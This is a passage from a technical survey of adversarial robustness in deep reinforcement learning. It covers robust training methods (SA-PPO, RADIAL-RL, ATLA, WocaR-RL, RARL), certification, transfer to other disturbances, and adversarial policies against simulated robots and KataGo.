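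Convex relaxation replaces each unit by a straight line that lies on or above it over the whole range, here $(0.2+d)/2$ and $(0.2-d)/2$. These lines add up to 0.2 for every $d$, and this limit is exact here. In a large network the limit is usually too high, but the true change in action can't exceed it, so training that makes the limit small also keeps the change small.

A Q-network's action either changes or stays the same, so SA-DQN instead penalises observations that threaten the lead of the preferred action $a^*$:

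$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\; -c\Big\}.$$

If $a^*$ leads by 0.5 under the worst observation and $c$ is 1, the penalty is −0.5, and training keeps widening the lead until it reaches 1. This is close to training a classifier with $a^*$ as the correct label.

When trained with convex relaxation, SA-DQN scored 21 in Pong and about 44,700 in Road Runner, with or without a ten-step PGD attack of radius 1/255 on its frames. When trained with a PGD search instead, it scored 34,032 in Road Runner without an attack and 20,402 with one. For robots, the noisy search did better than the relaxation. Under the strongest attack in Humanoid, policies trained with the noisy search scored 6,074, those trained with the relaxation scored 4,690, and ordinary PPO scored 884.

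The penalty sometimes raised clean scores as well. In Humanoid, whose policy observes 376 numbers, the clean score rose from 5,271 to 6,624, and Zhang and colleagues saw this improvement consistently across repeated training runs. But in their 2021 paper, SA-PPO had a lower clean score than ordinary PPO in Ant (4,292 against 5,687) and about half its score in HalfCheetah (3,632 against 7,117). So although the penalty is formally a regulariser, it improves clean scores only in some tasks.

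Even where clean scores rise, the reason may not be the same as for classifiers. These policies train and play in the same simulator, where they can always collect more data, so they have no fixed training set to overfit. The penalty probably helps by making learning more stable.

### RADIAL-RL

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) also uses computed limits on a network's outputs, but builds them into an adversarial version of the training loss. Its method, RADIAL-RL, works with deep Q-networks, A3C and PPO. For Q-networks, it minimises

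$$\kappa\, L_{\text{standard}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{adv}}.$$

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) describes two versions of the adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$. One is a strict upper bound on the ordinary loss under any perturbation within the radius. The other penalises overlap between the ranges of Q-values that perturbations could produce for different actions.

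Suppose the Q-value of moving left could lie anywhere from 8 to 12, and that of moving right from 7 to 9. The network gives left the higher Q-value on the true frame, but the ranges overlap between 8 and 9, so a perturbation might make right look better. Training pushes the ranges apart. This version worked better in practice, perhaps because a policy only needs its Q-values in the right order, and keeping the loss low for every perturbation is a stricter requirement.

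### Training against an adversary that learns

A smooth policy can still choose a dangerous route. If a robot walks along the edge of a cliff, even a small change of action can be fatal, and a penalty on such changes does not teach it to keep away from the edge. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues distinguish this weakness of the policy itself from the sensitivity of its network. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), addresses it by letting the agent experience the consequences of attacks:

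$$\max_\pi \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot\,|\,\nu(s_t)).$$

Training alternates between the agent's policy π and the adversary ν. With ν fixed, the agent plays episodes on perturbed observations, and PPO updates π to increase the agent's reward. With π fixed, ν perturbs the observations in new episodes, and PPO updates ν to reduce that reward. In the experiments, π and ν each got one update per round.

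Regular updates keep the adversary suited to the current policy. But the adversary is never fully trained against any one version of the policy, and alternating between the two may not converge to the policy that performs best against the worst adversary.

Against a fixed adversary, the agent faces a partially observed problem, where memory helps. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried policies with an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. They trained 21 agents per method and reported the one with median robustness. In Ant, the strongest attack gave these scores:

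| Training in Ant, ℓ∞ radius 0.15 | No attack | Strongest of six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,687 | −872 |
| PPO with memory | 5,696 | −513 |
| ATLA | 4,894 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,612 | 716 |
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 |

Memory alone achieved little, and the learned adversary alone achieved much less than the penalty. All three together beat the penalty alone and kept most of the clean score. In Hopper, though, no strength of the penalty matched ATLA, and the penalty cut the clean score to 1,436 at κ = 1, the largest value tried. These results support the view that the network's sensitivity and the policy's choice of route need separate remedies.

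### Worst-case-aware training

An adversary that learns also needs episodes of its own. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, report that ATLA took 5 million steps in Hopper, compared with 2 million for SA-PPO. Their method, WocaR-RL, estimates the worst case from the agent's ordinary episodes. For a policy that always takes the same action on a given observation, it learns a second Q-function that satisfies

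$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big],$$

where $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains every action that some false observation within the radius could cause in state $s'$. Like the Bellman equation for the strongest adversary, this one accounts for later attacks. Convex relaxation gives a set that contains all of $A_{\text{adv}}$ and possibly other actions, so the exact solution for that larger set can be too pessimistic but never too optimistic. The network that learns $\underline{Q}$ has errors of its own, however, so its output isn't a guarantee.

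The policy then learns to favour actions with high ordinary and worst-case values. Suppose a robot can walk home along a cliff for a return of 10 or inland for a return of 8. An adversary could make it fall off the cliff, for a return of −90, but reduce the inland return only to 7. If the worst-case value counts half as much as the ordinary one, the cliff route scores 10 − 45 = −35 and the inland route scores 8 + 3.5 = 11.5. A higher weight on the worst case makes the policy more robust but lowers its return on unperturbed observations.

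WocaR-RL also uses the smoothness penalty, but multiplies it in each state by

$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

This weight measures how much the choice of action matters, unlike the preference gap that Lin and colleagues used to time their attacks. Without the weight, robustness fell in all four robots that Liang and colleagues tested.

### How stronger attacks change the ranking

Liang and colleagues compared WocaR-RL with earlier methods, including PA-ATLA, which is ATLA with Sun and colleagues' adversary in place of the original one. For each method, they trained 30 agents, chose one with middling performance and averaged its score over 50 episodes. For each kind of learned attack, they trained 100 adversaries and reported the agent's lowest score against them. The ATLA policies in the table have memory and the smoothness penalty.

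| Robot and ℓ∞ radius | Training | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary (Zhang and colleagues) | Learned adversary (Sun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, 0.05 | PPO | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 5,251 | 4,494 | 3,572 | 3,320 | 1,395 |
| | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
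| | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 4,024 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| | WocaR-PPO | 4,156 | 4,177 | 4,093 | 3,770 | 2,722 |
| Ant, 0.15 | PPO | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 5,076 | 4,777 | 3,731 | 3,188 | 1,544 |
| | ATLA | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |
| | WocaR-PPO | 5,596 | 5,284 | 4,339 | 3,822 | 3,164 |

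In Walker2d, RADIAL-PPO has the best score without an attack and under MAD, but ranks fourth of the five defences under robust Sarsa. SA-PPO ranks third under robust Sarsa and last under both learned adversaries. In Ant, ATLA and PA-ATLA look equally good until they are tested against Sun and colleagues' adversary, under which ATLA scores 220 and PA-ATLA scores 2,986.

PA-ATLA was trained against that kind of adversary, so the last column overstates its robustness. In Hopper, it scored 2,521 against Sun and colleagues' adversary but only 1,529 against Zhang and colleagues'. Liang and colleagues also saw signs in its movement that it had overfitted to one attacker. In Walker2d, the PA-ATLA robot hopped on one leg, while the WocaR-PPO robot kept its body low.

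WocaR-PPO leads in the last three columns for both robots, and it needed fewer training steps than ATLA, PA-ATLA or RADIAL-PPO. But some of its leads are small. Under Zhang and colleagues' adversary in Walker2d, it beats ATLA by 107 points, while the standard deviation of ATLA's score across episodes was 707.

The ranking of defences also depends on the attack in Atari games. In Road Runner with a perturbation radius of 3/255, RADIAL-DQN scored 38,576 under ten-step PGD and SA-DQN scored 20,678. Under Sun and colleagues' adversary, RADIAL-DQN fell to 1,290 and SA-DQN to 5,516. WocaR-DQN did best against that adversary with 8,239, but it had scored 44,156 without an attack. At a radius of 1/255, all three scored more than 36,000 against the same adversary, so much of their protection was limited to very small perturbations.

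### Guarantees for actions and for returns

A certificate is a proof that no permitted attack can lower a policy's score below some limit.

Convex relaxation can certify single actions. For SA-DQN in Pong, it proved that no perturbation within a radius of 1/255 could change the action on any frame of the test games, which also guarantees the score in those games. It certified 98.4 per cent of the actions in BankHeist, but only 47.5 per cent in Road Runner. Even in BankHeist, the adversary might change the action on 16 steps in every 1,000. After such a step, the game may enter states that the test games never reached, and the certificates no longer limit the loss of score.

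Randomised smoothing takes another approach. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and chooses the most common answer. If a noisy copy gets a certain answer with probability $p$, then after any fixed perturbation of ℓ2 length ε it gets that answer with a probability of at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\varepsilon/\sigma\big),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given number. With $p$ = 0.95 and ε half as large as σ, the guarantee is 0.87.

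The proof for classifiers requires the adversary to fix its perturbation before the random noise is drawn. In an episode, the adversary chooses each perturbation after seeing how the agent reacted to earlier noise. Suppose noise sends a robot into either of two corridors with equal probability, and the adversary then has to push the robot's observation left in one corridor and right in the other. By waiting to see which corridor the robot enters, the adversary can always choose the correct direction, which a plan made in advance would get wrong half the time. Because its perturbations depend on the noise, the attacked observations are no longer the noisy ones shifted by a fixed amount, and the proof fails.

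Kumar and colleagues' policy smoothing fixes the argument by giving the adversary one ℓ2 budget for the whole episode. The formula then holds even if the adversary adapts, with $p$ as the probability that the noisy policy reaches a given return. With the same numbers as before, the formula guarantees a probability of at least 0.87, compared with 0.70 from the earlier bound of ε/2σ on the total variation distance.

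But this covers much smaller budgets than those in the Atari tests. Changing all 84 × 84 pixels of a frame by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 84/255 = 0.33, and over 100 such frames the total length is 3.3. Even with σ = 1, a perturbation of that length lowers the guarantee from 95 per cent to 5 per cent, and on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that much noise would make the game almost unrecognisable.

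CROP, another smoothing method, can certify each action separately by averaging the Q-values over noisy observations. If Q-values lie between 0 and 1 and the two best averages are $q_1$ and $q_2$, no perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big)$$

can change the action. With averages of 0.8 and 0.6 and σ = 0.1, that is about 0.03, less than a tenth of the length of the frame perturbation above.

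In a game without random events, CROP bounds the return by following every action it can't rule out and taking the lowest return on any branch. This covers adversaries that adapt, because the branches include every sequence of actions they could cause. But two possible actions at each of 20 steps already produce more than a million branches. Liang and colleagues note that both smoothing methods certify policies after training, so the methods complement robust training more than they replace it.

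### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

The scores above date from 2020 to 2022, but researchers still use some of the attacks that produced them. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses robust Sarsa and both learned adversaries to test combinations of penalties on simulated robots. It trains the attackers separately for each policy, which takes a lot of computing. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also list the amount of computing required among the field's open problems, along with scaling and generalisation.

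The 2026 results are for the agent that did best under attack, whereas Zhang and colleagues and Liang and colleagues reported typical agents. This makes a large difference when training runs vary a lot. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs of the same method averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. So a 2026 score higher than those in the table above would not by itself show that the newer methods are better.

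Most of this research concerns policies that act without predicting what will happen next. *ARB4WM* (2026) introduces a benchmark for agents with a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change. The paper argues that earlier tests don't show which part of a world model causes a failure.

*RoAd-RL* (2026) and *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) each present a new library meant to make comparisons easier. Chen and colleagues tested 17 robust methods under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance, including false observations. On average the robust methods did better than standard ones, but both got markedly worse as the disturbances grew. Among the methods in their library that learn by interacting with the environment, only ATLA, with and without the smoothness penalty, was designed to defend against false observations. Their results therefore can't confirm or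 overturn the 2022 ranking of SA-PPO, RADIAL-RL and WocaR-RL.

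## Whether training against one disturbance protects against others

Researchers mostly tested the defences in the last section against false observations, the same kind of disturbance they had used in training. A working robot may never meet an adversary, but it will carry unfamiliar loads and cross wet floors. Adversarial training regularises a policy in the practical sense if it raises the return under such changes, or in the original environment without an attack. It usually raised photograph classifiers' error on unperturbed images, but it has improved some policies.

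### Forces in place of modelling errors

A policy that learns in a simulator can fail on a real robot because the simulator's masses and frictions are slightly wrong. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating such errors as extra forces. For example, a policy that pushes a 4 kg body with a force of 10 newtons accelerates it at 2.5 m/s². If the body's mass is really 5 kg, the acceleration is only 2 m/s². An adversary that pushes back on the 4 kg body with 2 newtons also reduces the acceleration to 2 m/s². A policy that copes with every opposing push of up to 2 newtons can therefore handle the 5 kg body, provided it never pushes harder than 10 newtons.

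RARL trains an adversary network that applies forces to chosen points on the robot and whose reward is the negative of the policy's. Training alternates between the policy and the adversary, as it later did in ATLA, where the adversary alters observations instead. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 RARL policies for each of five simulated robots, from different random starting points, and compared them with ordinary TRPO policies. They then varied the mass of the robot's torso and the friction of the floor. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, the RARL policies scored higher than the TRPO policies at most combinations of mass and friction.

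The forces didn't match these changes exactly, since Hopper's adversary could push only on the foot, while the test changed the torso. But the adversary had learnt to counteract gravity and reduce friction when the foot touched the ground, so the policy had in effect trained on a slippery floor.

How much RARL helps also depends on how good the ordinary policies are. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) used much larger changes in mass and friction than earlier work because ordinary reinforcement learning already withstood the smaller ones.

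RARL's training can become unstable if the adversary learns faster than the policy. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) restrains the adversary through the training objective. Policies trained this way, against forces alone, coped better with both forces and changed masses, most clearly when balancing a double pendulum. As a reference, the paper uses domain randomisation, which trains on randomly varied masses and frictions. This method needs no adversary, but its success depends on the ranges chosen for the masses and frictions.

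### Altered actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the policy's actions. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action $\bar a$ replaces the policy's action $a$ with probability α. In the noisy version, the robot always carries out the mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a.$$

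Suppose the policy commands a torque of 0.5, the adversary chooses −1, and α is 0.1. In the probabilistic version, the robot applies 0.5 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise. In the noisy version, it applies 0.35 every time. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to sudden pushes and the noisy one to a constant force, such as extra weight.

The probabilistic version is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, and it always has a deterministic best policy, while the noisy version may need a stochastic one. In both versions, the user only has to choose α, not describe an uncertainty set. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) later gave an algorithm for the probabilistic version that needs at most a constant factor more samples than the best possible method.

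Adversarial training can change which route a policy prefers. Suppose a robot can cross a narrow bridge in ten steps for a return of 10, or take a detour for 8, and gets nothing if it falls. If the adversary controls one step in twenty and would walk the robot off the bridge, the robot gets across with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. The expected return from the bridge is then only about 6, so the robust policy takes the detour. The detour would also help on an icy day, but on a calm day the robot would get 2 less than by crossing the bridge.

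Tessler and colleagues used DDPG, an algorithm that learns a single action for each observation by following the gradient of an estimated Q-function. They chose the settings on Hopper, where they tested policies at masses not used in training, then applied them to other simulated robots. On most of these robots, both action-robust versions beat ordinary DDPG, with and without perturbations. They therefore called action robustness an "implicit regularization".

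One exception was balancing a pole on a cart, where the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary DDPG. The paper suggests that the settings from Hopper may not have suited this task, or that the adversary may have been strong enough to stop the policy from ever learning to balance. Another exception was Hopper, where the probabilistic version did better than the noisy one, although the noisy one was meant to resemble a change of mass. An intuitive resemblance between two disturbances therefore doesn't reliably predict whether training against one will protect against the other.

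The adversary also pushes the agent into states it would not otherwise visit, which could help it learn even if the robust objective did not. To separate the two effects, Tessler and colleagues kept the robust objective but let the agent act alone while it collected data. The noisy version kept nearly all of its advantage. The probabilistic version also needed the adversary to interfere during data collection, so its gains depend partly on better exploration.

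### Returns when nothing attacks

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2020) aimed mainly to improve learning. In many physical tasks the environment changes smoothly from one state to the next, so they reasoned that a good policy should act similarly in similar states. They penalised policies that didn't, which left fewer to search through. They report that TRPO and DDPG needed less data to learn with the penalty, and that the resulting policies also withstood errors in measuring the state.

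In 2020, Zhang and colleagues added a similar penalty to DDPG, this time to defend against false observations. The table compares the returns of agents with and without robust training when they are not under attack.

| Robot | Robust training | Ordinary policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RARL | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Walker2d | RARL | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Hopper | RARL | 3,614 | 3,590 |
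| Swimmer | RARL | 358 | 354 |
| Ant | DDPG with penalty | 1,487 | 2,254 |
| Walker2d | DDPG with penalty | 1,870 | 4,540 |
| Hopper | DDPG with penalty | 3,302 | 3,128 |
| Reacher | DDPG with penalty | −4.4 | −5.2 |

The RARL rows give the best policy that each method produced. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL scored higher in all four of these tasks, including the two where its best policy was slightly worse. The adversary thus seems to prevent failed training runs more than it improves the successful ones. (Each RARL iteration can include several policy updates, however, and Pinto and colleagues matched the two methods by the number of iterations, so RARL may also have had more training.)

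The DDPG rows give the policy with median robustness out of 11 training runs. The penalty appears to help mainly where ordinary training gives poor results. The large gains for DDPG are in Ant and Walker2d, where ordinary DDPG did badly, though in Walker2d the penalty only brought it up to about the level of ordinary PPO. In Hopper, where ordinary DDPG already did as well as PPO, the penalty brought no gain. In Ant, which ordinary PPO had learnt well, SA-PPO's penalty lowered the return.

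### Brightness, blur and rotation

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari policies on simple image changes that require no knowledge of the policy. The table shows the percentage of the score lost, where 100 means the lowest possible score. SA-DDQN is a variant of SA-DQN, and the blur replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

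| Game and change | Ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, pixels × 1.2, then + 40 | 97.1 | 88.1 | 95.9 |
| BankHeist, blur over 5 × 5 pixels | 98.3 | 0.3 | 98.5 |
| BankHeist, rotation by 1.4° | 100 | 100 | 99.2 |
| BankHeist, shift by 1 pixel each way | 98.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Pong, pixels × 1.7, then + 40 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Pong, blur over 3 × 3 pixels | 100 | 80.5 | 90.1 |
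| Pong, rotation by 3° | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Pong, shift by 2 pixels and 1 pixel | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Every policy also lost at least 96 per cent of its score under a slight change of perspective and under compression artefacts. Korkmaz reused the sizes of these changes from earlier tests, where they had already ruined ordinary policies. Because they all lost nearly everything, these results can't be used to rank the policies. The scores differed greatly only under blur, where the adversarially trained policies did better.

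Korkmaz found stronger evidence by varying the size of the change. Raising every pixel by 3.1 to 20, on a scale from 0 to 255, made the adversarially trained policy's performance collapse but barely affected the ordinary policy. Korkmaz reports that ordinary policies were also more robust over a wide range of changes in contrast, rotation and compression.

Zhang and colleagues trained SA-DQN with a radius of 1 on the same scale, so even the smallest of these brightness changes is about three times what the method was designed for. Its failure there doesn't contradict its guarantees. But the ordinary policy had no protection at any radius and still did better, so the size of the change can't explain the difference between them. The comparison doesn't show whether training at a larger radius, or on frames of varying brightness, would remove SA-DQN's weakness.

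Adversarial training can make a linear policy safer against small attacks but more fragile to changes in brightness. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions by a weighted sum of 7,000 pixel values, and the right action leads by 50. Half of the ordinary policy's weights are 0.01 and half are −0.01. An adversary who can change each pixel by 1 can shift the sum by 70, enough to reverse the choice. Darkening every pixel by 20 has no effect, because the weights cancel. Suppose adversarial training then leaves only 700 weights, all equal to 0.01. The adversary can now shift the sum by only 7, but darkening every pixel by 20 lowers it by 140.

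Korkmaz's explanation is based on spatial frequency. Adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail to a picture, while a change of brightness affects the whole picture. Training against fine detail may therefore leave a policy more vulnerable to coarse changes. The results for blur fit this explanation, since blurring mainly affects fine detail, but they conflict with the broader claim in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) that adversarially trained policies generalise much less well than ordinary ones.

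### Perturbations that work in several games

Adversarial training might also fail to remove weaknesses that come from the games themselves. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, computed a perturbation from a single frame of one Atari game and added it to every frame of another. The perturbation was small enough that random noise of the same ℓ2 length lowered the score by only 3 to 8 per cent.

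With an attack that favours changing few pixels, the borrowed perturbations reduced performance by 31 to 99 per cent in six games. With another standard attack, the reduction was less than 4 per cent in three of the six, so the result depends heavily on the attack used to compute the perturbation. In JamesBond, reusing one perturbation from another episode of the same game reduced performance by 61 per cent, compared with 10 per cent when a new one was computed for each frame. The reused perturbation kept pushing the policy towards the same action, which stopped the player from jumping far enough over obstacles.

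Korkmaz then took perturbations from ordinary policies and applied them to SA-DDQN:

| Game | Random noise | Perturbation from the same game | Perturbation from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 2% | 40% | 55% |
| Pong | 2% | 100% | 66% |
| BankHeist | 6% | 76% | 24% |

These losses are large, but the perturbations probably exceeded the limit used in training. In Pong, Zhang and colleagues' SA-DQN policy had certificates that all its actions would stay the same if no pixel changed by more than 1/255. If Korkmaz's policy was similar, a perturbation that removed its whole score must have changed some pixels by more than 1/255. A limit on the ℓ2 length allows this, because an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels.

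Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that SA-DDQN's most sensitive pixels are in different parts of the screen from the ordinary policy's. This seems to conflict with the claim that the two kinds of policy share their weaknesses, but both could be true, because a network can be sensitive in many directions and a perturbation computed for one policy needs only one of them to work on the other. Korkmaz also found that in RoadRunner and Freeway the adversarially trained policy's sensitivity varied more from frame to frame than the ordinary policy's. That comparison uses gradients instead of scores, so we can't tell how much perturbing the more sensitive frames would lower the score.

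### What predicts protection

Adversarial training is most likely to protect against a new disturbance when the adversary could have produced it, or something close to it, during training. For example, an adversary that applies forces can imitate the effect of a wrong mass. But if the adversary can change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, it can't imitate even a tiny movement of the picture, because moving a white ball on a black background by one pixel changes some pixels by the full 255 levels. Robust training guarantees nothing outside the set of trained disturbances, where the policy may do better or worse than an ordinary one.

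A disturbance allowed in training can still defeat a policy if training never found it. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) froze trained policies and trained a new adversary against each for 200 episodes, using the same kinds of force as in RARL. One method tested was RAP, a follow-up to RARL from *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) that trains against a population of adversaries. RAP had learnt to balance a pendulum despite its training adversaries, but it failed against the new one.

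Making the training adversary stronger doesn't always help. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an adversary with unlimited force could always stop the policy from doing its task. Tessler and colleagues found that giving the adversary more updates relative to the policy lowered performance.

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest independent test in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than 60 tasks in which users can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment. In HalfCheetah, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or the actions. Ordinary PPO lost return quickly as the noise grew, but it lost less if it had trained with the noise, even though no adversary had chosen that noise.

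They also compared robust methods on two robot-arm tasks, opening a door and lifting an object. The door's distance varied with the height of its handle, and the object's position varied with its colour. RSC, which was designed for such misleading correlations, was more robust than ATLA, which was designed for false observations. But these changes were also present during training, so the experiment compares how well the methods learn under a disturbance, and it doesn't test whether protection carries over to a new one.

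A method can lose performance even under the kind of disturbance it was designed to handle. OMPO is meant to handle changing dynamics, but Gu and colleagues found that its performance dropped significantly when gravity and wind varied in Ant and when torso and foot lengths varied in Hopper.

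## Opponents and hostile text: adversaries not limited to small changes

An opponent in a game can make any legal move, and a stranger who writes a web page can fill it with any text. Neither has to keep changes within a fixed radius, a limit that most of the theory in the earlier sections depends on.

### Training without a radius

In a linear model, the adversary's effect is ε times the dual norm of the weights, so the penalty cannot be calculated without an ε. Suppose an adversary can replace any message sent to the first section's spam filter with one whose features are (0, 0). That message scores zero whatever the weights are, so the worst-case loss on every message is at least log 2, or 0.69. Weights of zero achieve exactly that loss, so adversarial training would produce a filter that ignores its input.

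The smoothness argument for policies fails in the same way. It bounds the loss of value by how much the policy's actions change within the perturbation set. If that set contains every possible observation, the change is small only for a policy that acts in much the same way whatever it observes. Certificates based on the range of a network's outputs also become useless, because the range over all inputs will normally include every action.

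The rules of the game still limit an opponent, and so does the effort needed to find an attack. If the victim's policy is fixed, the opponent faces an ordinary MDP, like the learned adversaries that altered observations. A policy's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent gains against it than against perfect play. For example, if a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. The average gain against perfect play is zero, so the policy's exploitability is 0.25. In a large game nobody can compute the best opponent, and training an opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

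### Simulated wrestling and football

An attacker usually can't edit another agent's observations directly, but can influence them by moving. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Policies*, using games between simulated robots that observe their own joints and their opponent's. The victims had trained against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. Each adversary trained against one frozen victim for only 20 million steps, and could see the victim's actions but not its weights.

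In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of the time, while the adversary won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over untouched. In a penalty shoot-out, an adversary that never stood up also did better against the median victim than any ordinary opponent. In sumo, where falling over loses the match, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of matches, but against two others the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent, less than ordinary opponents did.

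To check that the harm came through the runner's observations, Gleave and colleagues fixed its reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value. With this change, the runner beat the adversary 99 per cent of the time, but its losses to the ordinary blocker rose from 47 to 78 per cent. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the adversary's success, because opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of the time in the blocking and sumo games.

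Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10 per cent. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against ordinary opponents. One trained against both kept most of that skill, though the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 48 to 57 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original had. But they won by tripping the runner, so the retraining seems to have made it harder to confuse.

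### A superhuman Go program

Those robots were not very good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search explores what might follow. With 4,096 visits per move, the measure of how much it searches, KataGo plays much better than the best humans. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

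Training the first adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. A hard-coded rule about passing stopped this attack, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched version and got a different adversary, which lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. This adversary won every game when the patched program played without search and 95.7 per cent when it used 4,096 visits per move. Against the unpatched program, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits, a search that takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo by their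 estimate, or 10 per cent by a later one.

For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture. Although the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, the adversary loses to amateurs.

The attack also transferred weakly to two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learnt the attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

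### Defences for Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon lost all 50 test games against a version with 32 visits. But after more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two further defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary against the current victim and training the victim against the newest adversary. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the vulnerability. The table shows how adversaries trained against each victim performed. The last column includes the training of any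 earlier adversary that these adversaries started from.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
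| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is so high because the transformer had trained only briefly. Adapting the existing adversary to the transformer took less compute than training the transformer.

Each kind of adversarial training protected against the attacks used in it. KataGo's own training stopped the original ring attack. The nine-round victim, given enough search, lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. It also gained some protection from new adversaries. The one that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. The transformer lost 2.5 per cent of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, although that adversary had never trained against it.

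Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People see only slight differences between the variants and find them all equally easy to stop, but the networks didn't learn the general rule. The exception was the attack in the table's first row, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

Mądry and colleagues train image classifiers by computing a new attack on every image in every batch. In Go, nine rounds of adversarial training produced only nine adversaries, and training them took 18 times as much computing as training the victim against them. The defence may have failed because the victim was trained against too few attacks. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and they suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less computing.

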